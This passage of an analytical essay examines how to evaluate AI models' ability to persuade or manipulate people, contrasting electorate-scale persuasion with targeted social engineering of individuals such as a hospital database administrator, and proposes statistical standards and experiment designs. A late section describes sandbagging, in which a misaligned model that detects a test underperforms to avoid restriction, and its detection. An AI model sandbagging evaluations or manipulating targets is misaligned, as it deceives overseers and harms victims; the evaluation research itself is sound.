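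Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get that attention. In two experiments with about 10,400 people, they found chatbots roughly as persuasive as videos and campaign advertisements. When they then offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot, through advertisements on Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the offer and 73 of them (fewer than one in 100) wrote at least two messages.

The estimated cost of each persuaded voter is the cost of a conversation divided by an assumed lasting effect of 5 percentage points. The estimate for ordinary video advertisements is based on the assumption that their effect outside an experiment is only 1% of their effect inside it, which was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. The last row of the table uses the median estimate, 14%, instead.

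| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, recruited by advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, on a paid panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement, lowest expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video advertisement, median expert estimate | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

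The chatbot looks cheaper than video advertisements only under the most pessimistic assumption about the advertisements. With the median estimate, it costs about seven to ten times as much as they do. The chatbot figures also assume that its full effect in a survey would carry over to the real world, which favors the chatbot. Even then, Chen and colleagues calculated that showing their advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain only about 57,000 votes. They expected the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

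Tadepalli looks for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, although a late shift caused by the advertisements should have helped the Republicans. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

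Linch defines persuasion broadly to include deception and building relationships, and gives more weight to this lack of visible impact than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between an ordinary person and a typical professional persuader.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. An advertisement with AI-generated pictures doesn't test what a model can do in conversation. Parties lose elections for many reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The low response rates are more convincing, because they measure whether people respond at all, which laboratory experiments skip. Together with Kalla's experiment, they are good evidence that AI conversations aren't yet moving electorates by much.

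### Would missing mass effects reveal missing targeted ones?

The sceptics mostly limit their claims to politics, and Tadepalli explicitly covers only political and social media persuasion. A developer who treated the quiet midterms as evidence that a model couldn't manipulate an administrator would be claiming more than the sceptics do.

Some targeted attackers have much less trouble getting attention. A stranger texting voters about an election gets few replies, while 54% of people in one phishing experiment clicked on an AI-written email. An attacker who poses as a colleague gives the target a reason to respond, and an AI company's own staff talk with its models every day. Cost is also less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues paid about $0.05 for the computing in each conversation, and nearly all the rest of their spending went on finding people willing to talk. An attacker who already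 has the administrator's email address can avoid that expense.

The same response rates that are poor for a candidate might be very good for a fraudster, who can use any victim. If 1.7% of 100,000 people reply and 10–20% of those keep talking for an hour, the campaign has had long conversations with 170 to 340 people.

Targeted influence would also be almost invisible in election results. If a model manipulated 1,000 chosen people in a country of 100 million, and all of them changed their vote, they would make up 0.001% of the population, far less than the midterm polls' error of about four percentage points. Many victims would not know they had been manipulated. Those who found out might be too embarrassed to report it, and a company might keep a breach quiet.

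Seeing no sign of influence is stronger evidence against it when we would be likely to notice it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of influence is happening, then sees no sign of it. If they would have noticed it 90% of the time, their estimate should fall to about 9%. If they would have noticed it only 10% of the time, it should fall only to about 47%. We would probably notice a large shift in an electorate but could easily miss the manipulation of a few officials, so seeing no sign of that manipulation should lower our estimate much less.

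Sceptics can reasonably reply that some targeted attacks do leave traces, because banks count missing money and hospitals eventually discover stolen records. If AI had made such attacks easy for everyone, losses should have risen sharply, and someone would probably have noticed. This is a reason to doubt that successful attacks are widespread, but it is much weaker evidence against rare attacks, or against influence that causes no countable loss, such as persuading a legislator to change a vote. In at least one known case, fraudsters have already used AI to help deceive a bank's chairman.

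### Mistakes in the opposite direction

A small average effect can't rule out very large effects on a few people, but there may be none. No experiment of a realistic size could rule out one highly susceptible person in 100,000, whether it tested an AI model, a human salesman or a leaflet. If that uncertainty proved that a model had dangerous influence, it would prove the same of the leaflet. It does mean that the developer hasn't shown that the model is unable to influence people dangerously, but anyone who says the model can do so needs evidence too.

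A large average also doesn't show power over a chosen person. Kalla's openly persuasive conversation moved answers by 21 percentage points, which means that it changed the answers of 21 people in every 100 if it pushed nobody the other way. An attacker who needed to persuade one particular person would then have failed about four times in five, even though the person had nothing to lose by changing their answer. The large average in the British experiments could mean that everyone came to favour a policy somewhat more, but nobody became willing to do anything they would previously have refused.

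Laboratory studies also pay participants to give the model several minutes of attention. An administrator can delete the email, as many people do. Applying a large laboratory average to her is much the same mistake as applying a small one.

### An electorate and an administrator

A small average is the best evidence that a model can't influence people dangerously when the danger is that it shifts an electorate through open argument. The number of votes a campaign gains is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each of them, so differences between people hardly matter. Ordinary adults on a panel are also a fair stand-in for voters, and a stated voting intention is reasonably close to a vote. The evaluator still has to test the model at its best and decide what counts as small. The 57,000 votes in Chen and colleagues' calculation are about 0.04% of the people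 who would see the advertisement, but they could decide a close race if enough of them were in one place.

Harm to vulnerable users is a harder case. The total damage could be large, and a small average effect among healthy adults is weak evidence that vulnerable people are safe, because the studies mostly leave them out.

A small average effect is especially poor evidence of safety when a model could cause harm by influencing just one person, such as an administrator who reveals her password. The average doesn't show how much the model would influence her, few participants do her job, and the studies measure opinions on policies, not willingness to reveal a password. A small average would still be some evidence that a very weak model can't influence people dangerously, because a system that can't hold a coherent conversation will fail at both debate and deception. But current models can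 out-argue expert debaters, so a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is generally incompetent.

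## What evidence would bear on targeted influence

To show that a model can't influence a chosen person, a developer needs a test of that ability. Whether developers run one depends partly on the rules they work under, and most of those rules are about large-scale harm.

### What company and EU rules ask for

Google DeepMind decides which models need extra safeguards by comparing them with "critical capability levels". Each level is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. It introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the likely result is "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with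 a world without generative AI.

This wording doesn't require many victims. A model could cause severe harm by persuading one engineer to shut down a power grid. But "systematically" suggests an effect that recurs across people, and the company introduces the risk as large-scale harm. It also recommends less protection against theft for a model at this level than for one that could automate AI research, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That reasoning fits a propaganda campaign better than it fits tricking someone into revealing a password, which an attacker can use within the hour.

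Version 3.1 adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It adds none for manipulation. A model that could persuade a hospital's database administrator to reveal her password might therefore fall below every threshold, even if the theft exposed every patient's records. Google DeepMind treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This is an inability argument, but the company commits to writing a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level, so it can rely on the argument without stating its premises.

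Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had some ability to influence people but was not near its alert threshold, though none of the tests below measured influence over a chosen person. The main evidence was the 610-person experiment with flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Outside testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies.

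Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on manipulation that covers threat models, capability assessment, elicitation and independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. The ban and the investigations mostly concern influence over populations rather than specific people. Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

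Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess four systemic risks. One is harmful manipulation, which the code defines to cover the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition may not cover the hospital's administrator, who makes few high-stakes decisions but has a valuable password.

### The 0.1% standard

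Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a numerical standard for arguing that a model is unable to manipulate people. Evaluators would let the model attempt manipulation in a range of realistic settings and count its successes. The developer could claim inability if, for example, it was 99% confident that the model succeeded in fewer than 0.1% of attempts on each task.

To see how many attempts this takes, suppose the true success rate is exactly 0.1%. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is then 0.999ⁿ. For 99% confidence, a run of failures that long must have at most a 1% chance of happening:

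0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

The evaluator therefore needs 4,603 attempts without a success. A test planned to allow one success needs about 6,640. The same calculation gives the limits for other numbers of attempts:

| Independent attempts, all failures | Success rate ruled out with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14% or more |
| 421 (the size of the chat group for Gemini 3 Pro) | 1.1% or more |
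| 4,603 | 0.1% or more |
| 46,050 | 0.01% or more |

The cost need not be prohibitive. Chen and colleagues spent $2.39 per conversation on a paid panel, so 4,603 conversations would cost about $11,000 per task, although realistic tasks would cost more.

A model can meet the standard and still fail the test. If its true success rate is 0.05%, it has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,603 attempts without a success. Its true rate would have to be about one in 44,000 for it to have a 90% chance of passing. Developers carry the burden of proof, and can run more attempts if they find the test too strict.

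The choice of task matters just as much. In the German university experiment, 10% of staff with public information about them clicked on emails personalised by small language models, and 3–6% clicked on a generic email written by a person. Even a mediocre human writer can get far more than 0.1% of people to click a link, which is why Dassanayake and colleagues recommend comparing models with human baselines. The 0.1% threshold makes more sense for acts people would normally refuse, such as reading out a password.

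Even a model that meets the standard could do a lot of harm. If its true success rate is 0.05% and it makes one attempt on each of 100 million users, it will succeed with about 50,000 of them. Repeated attempts on the same person also raise the chance of success. If the model makes one attempt on an employee each day for 250 working days, and each attempt has an independent 0.05% chance of success, it has about a 12% chance of succeeding within the year.

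The standard is weakest when the attacker chooses the target. Suppose one person in 1,000 is in a condition that makes them give in 40% of the time, and nobody else ever does. The average success rate is 0.04%, which meets the standard. A random sample of 4,603 people would include four or five people in this condition, and there is a 16% chance that none of them would give in during the test. An attacker who could recognise the condition would succeed 40% of the time. The same problem applies to access, because a random sample of adults would contain very few people who control a hospital database. Dassanayake and colleagues ask for a wide range of human targets, but that doesn't guarantee enough people of the kind an attacker would choose.

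### Reporting more than the average

Developers could make the persuasion studies they already run more informative by publishing the share of people in each group whose ratings moved by at least 10, 30 or 50 points, and the limits these shares place on individual effects. Outside researchers could then calculate how many people's ratings might have moved a lot, although differences between quantiles would still not show which people they were.

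Researchers could also report the effect in the most responsive subgroup. This needs care, because some subgroup will always have the highest estimate. Suppose researchers divide 2,000 participants into 20 groups of 100, and the participants' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The estimated effect in each group has a standard error of 5 points. If the true effect were the same in every group, the highest of the 20 estimates would still be about 9 points above the average by chance.

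To avoid being misled, researchers can name in advance the groups they are worried about, or retest the most responsive group with new participants. A developer making a safety claim should also use the top of each group's confidence interval. With a standard error of 5 points, an estimated effect of 5 points is compatible with a true effect of almost 15 points.

A report of this kind could reveal a vulnerable group that the average had hidden, but only if members of that group took part and someone measured the trait that sets them apart.

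### Several attempts on the same person

Repeated attempts can show whether a few people give in consistently or everyone gives in occasionally. Let q be the share of people who comply with a single request and b the share who comply with both of two similar requests. If each person has a fixed chance of complying, and their two responses are otherwise independent, then:

variance of individual compliance rates = b − q²

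Suppose the same people receive two requests, and 10% comply with each. If everyone had the same 10% chance of complying, only 1% would comply with both. If 4% do, the variance in people's chances of complying is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

The phishing study at UC San Diego Health, which sent employees a different simulated email each month, shows that an experiment like this is practical. But people who comply the first time may become more careful, which would make b too low and lead researchers to underestimate how much people differ. Telling participants about the first deception before the second also makes them more alert, while waiting to tell them prolongs the deception. Spacing out the requests and varying the pretext would help with the learning effect, but not with the choice of when to tell participants.

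### A harmless secret

Google DeepMind's early tests of manipulation included attempts to get people to act. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at the company tested language models for several dangerous abilities. Dassanayake and colleagues say two of the tests, Money Talks and Charm Offensive, concerned building trust and rapport, and a third, Web of Lies, concerned making and defending a convincing falsehood. In a fourth, Hidden Agenda, the model tried to trick participants into doing something specific, such as clicking a suspicious link or running code. Manipulation and deception were the most advanced of the dangerous abilities tested, and larger models were more persuasive.

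Running unknown code at a chatbot's request resembles giving away a password much more than rating a farm subsidy policy does. A stronger test would recruit people whose jobs involve guarding something, such as hospital staff with database access. Each person would receive a secret code that opens nothing and agree that someone may try to get it from them in the next three months. They would earn a bonus for keeping it secret. The researchers would randomly assign each person to be approached by the model, by a skilled human social engineer, or by no one.

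Hardly anyone would reveal the code without being asked, so the approach would cause almost every disclosure. The human arm would show whether the model made the hospital less safe than it already was.

This would be the most direct evidence about someone like the administrator, but people who know an attempt is coming will probably be more careful than usual, which would make the model look weaker. They may also guard a worthless code less carefully than a real password, which would make the model look stronger. Researchers could study the second problem by varying the bonus. If 5% of people gave up the code with £10 at stake and almost none did with £500, the £10 result would be a poor guide to real passwords.

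The number of suitable people also limits what an experiment can show. If a hospital has 30 staff with access and none of them gives in, the evaluator can rule out only an average success rate of 14% or more. Reaching the 0.1% standard with one attempt per person would take more than 150 hospitals of that size. Making 154 attempts on each of the 30 staff would produce enough attempts, but they would not be independent and would provide little evidence about anyone else. At an AI company where only two or three people can copy a model's weights, no experiment with one attempt per person could come close to the 0.1% standard.

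### Personal information and long relationships

Evaluators could measure how much an attacker gains from researching the target by adding arms to the same experiment. In one arm, the model would have a file on the participant, compiled with their consent from their public posts, work calendar and colleagues' names. In another, it would have no file. A third arm, in which the model had somebody else's file, would show how much wrong guesses weaken the model's influence, but it couldn't replace the arm with no file.

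Large gains from tailoring are fairly easy to detect. If 5% of people reveal the code to a model with no file on them and 10% reveal it to a model with one, an experiment with about 435 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 10% and 12%, it needs about 3,800 in each arm for the same chance. Limiting some participants to a single message would help separate the effect of information the model had beforehand from the effect of information it gained during the conversation.

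Measuring influence that grows over months would take a longer experiment. Google DeepMind's manipulation level covers change over the course of a person's interactions with a model, but each participant in the Gemini 3 Pro experiment had only one conversation. Researchers could give volunteers a useful AI assistant for three months. At the end, that assistant would ask a random half of them for the secret code, and an unfamiliar assistant would make the same request of the other half. The difference in how often the two groups revealed the code would show how much the relationship added to the assistant's influence.

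Such a trial would take so long that the developer might release a newer model before it ended. Many people would also drop out, as some did in the week-long WhatsApp experiment, and those who stayed might be the ones who had grown most attached.

### Simulated people

Having a language model play the target is inexpensive and avoids harming or tiring human participants. Google DeepMind used a model to simulate the user when it counted manipulative tactics, and xAI based its assessment on a game between two models.

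These tests are most useful for studying what a model tries to do. The experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in gullible users, would have been unethical with real people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade almost every time when the subject was controversial or a conspiracy theory, and less often when it was clearly harmful. A low rate of attempts, like a refusal, is evidence about a model's safeguards rather than its ability to persuade.

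Simulations are much weaker evidence of success. A developer could easily run 4,603 conversations with a simulated administrator and record no successes, but they would all be with one simulator, which might have been trained to be suspicious, rather than with 4,603 different people. Changing the character's age or job in the simulator's instructions wouldn't solve this, because the same model would still generate each character's reactions.

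Researchers can check a simulator for ordinary adults and harmless requests by comparing its responses with those of real people in the same situation. Evaluators would most like to use simulators for cases such as a person in a manic episode or an employee facing blackmail. Simulators are less trustworthy in these cases because researchers have no experimental data to compare them with, since collecting it would be unethical.

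### Testing vulnerable people

People volunteering for the secret-code experiment can understand the risk and agree to be deceived. Someone in a psychotic episode may not be able to give meaningful consent, and explaining the deception afterwards might feed their suspicions. A teenager and a parent must both consent. People who depend on a chatbot for company could be hurt by learning that its friendliness was part of an experiment.

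Review by an ethics committee is a minimum. The committee that approved the Gemini 3 Pro experiment operates within Google DeepMind, though its chair and members are outside academics. For research on patients, a developer would also need clinicians who could stop the experiment, and probably a committee that the company doesn't run.

With a clinician's agreement, researchers could still test whether a model can persuade patients to do something good for them, such as keeping a regular bedtime. If one group followed such advice far more often than other people did, that would be a reason to give the group extra protection. This result would not show that the group would follow harmful advice just as readily, since people may resist suggestions they can see are bad for them.

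Developers can also study people who already use their models. If a developer releases a safer version to a random half of users before the rest, nobody faces more risk than they would have otherwise. Comparing the two halves can show whether the change reduced harm, but not how much harm the safer version still causes. Some groups will remain untested. A developer could plan its safeguards as if the model can influence these groups, and should not assume that they respond like everyone else.

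### Models that recognise a test

Inability arguments also depend on the model performing as well as it can in tests. A misaligned model that detects it is being tested may deliberately perform badly so that its developers don't restrict it, which researchers call sandbagging. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that this is especially awkward in tests of manipulation, because a model that deceived evaluators about its abilities would be manipulating them. A model may also fail because its safety training makes it refuse.

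When a model refuses to manipulate, evaluators can use a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, train the model further to manipulate, or find prompts that get around its safeguards. A version trained to manipulate would be dangerous if it leaked, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing the model in varied settings, with and without signs that anyone is watching, and looking for sudden improvements. Another method is to add random noise to the numbers that make up the model. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse as the noise increases, while one that is holding back may briefly improve, because the noise disrupts its sandbagging before it damages the ability. They caution that none of these methods can yet rule out sandbagging completely.

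One advantage of testing with real hospital staff is that their names, workplaces and replies would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a conversation about sleeping pills with an anonymous, paid panel member would. Simulated targets may give the most clues. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological and similar weapons, but its manipulation chapter has no section with that heading.

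### A claim the evidence can support

A developer can limit the scope of its safety case to what it has tested. After a successful secret-code experiment, the claim might be:

"We are 99% confident that a version of this model trained to manipulate, and given public information about its target, would obtain a secret code from fewer than 0.1% of hospital staff with database access in one text conversation of up to 30 minutes."

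This is far less reassuring than saying that the model can't manipulate people dangerously, but a reviewer can check it and see what it leaves out, such as cloned voices, months-long relationships, and staff at other kinds of organisation. The developer would still have to argue that people guard real passwords at least as carefully as they guarded the code.

A hospital could combine such a claim with its own safeguards. Suppose its filters limit each employee to 20 attempts a year. If each attempt succeeds with fewer than 0.1% of staff on average, the chance that a randomly chosen employee gives in during the year is below 2%. This holds however much employees differ, because a person's chance of giving in at least once can't exceed the sum of their chances on each attempt. But it assumes that later attempts work no better than the first, which is doubtful if the model learns from each refusal.

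The 2% limit doesn't apply to an employee the attacker picked because she seems easy to deceive. If the average comes from one person in 1,000 who always gives in, and the attacker finds that person, the first attempt will succeed. So the developer would need evidence about the people an attacker would pick, or evidence that something else would prevent the harm. For example, the hospital might require a second person to phone the IT department before anyone shares a password, and test whether staff follow the rule when a convincing message says there is no time.

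When Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it puts the model in a separate category and applies safeguards. A developer could do the same for targeted influence alone. It might present good evidence that a model is unlikely to sway an electorate, state that it can't rule out the model manipulating a chosen employee, and protect its own staff and its customers as if the model could manipulate them.
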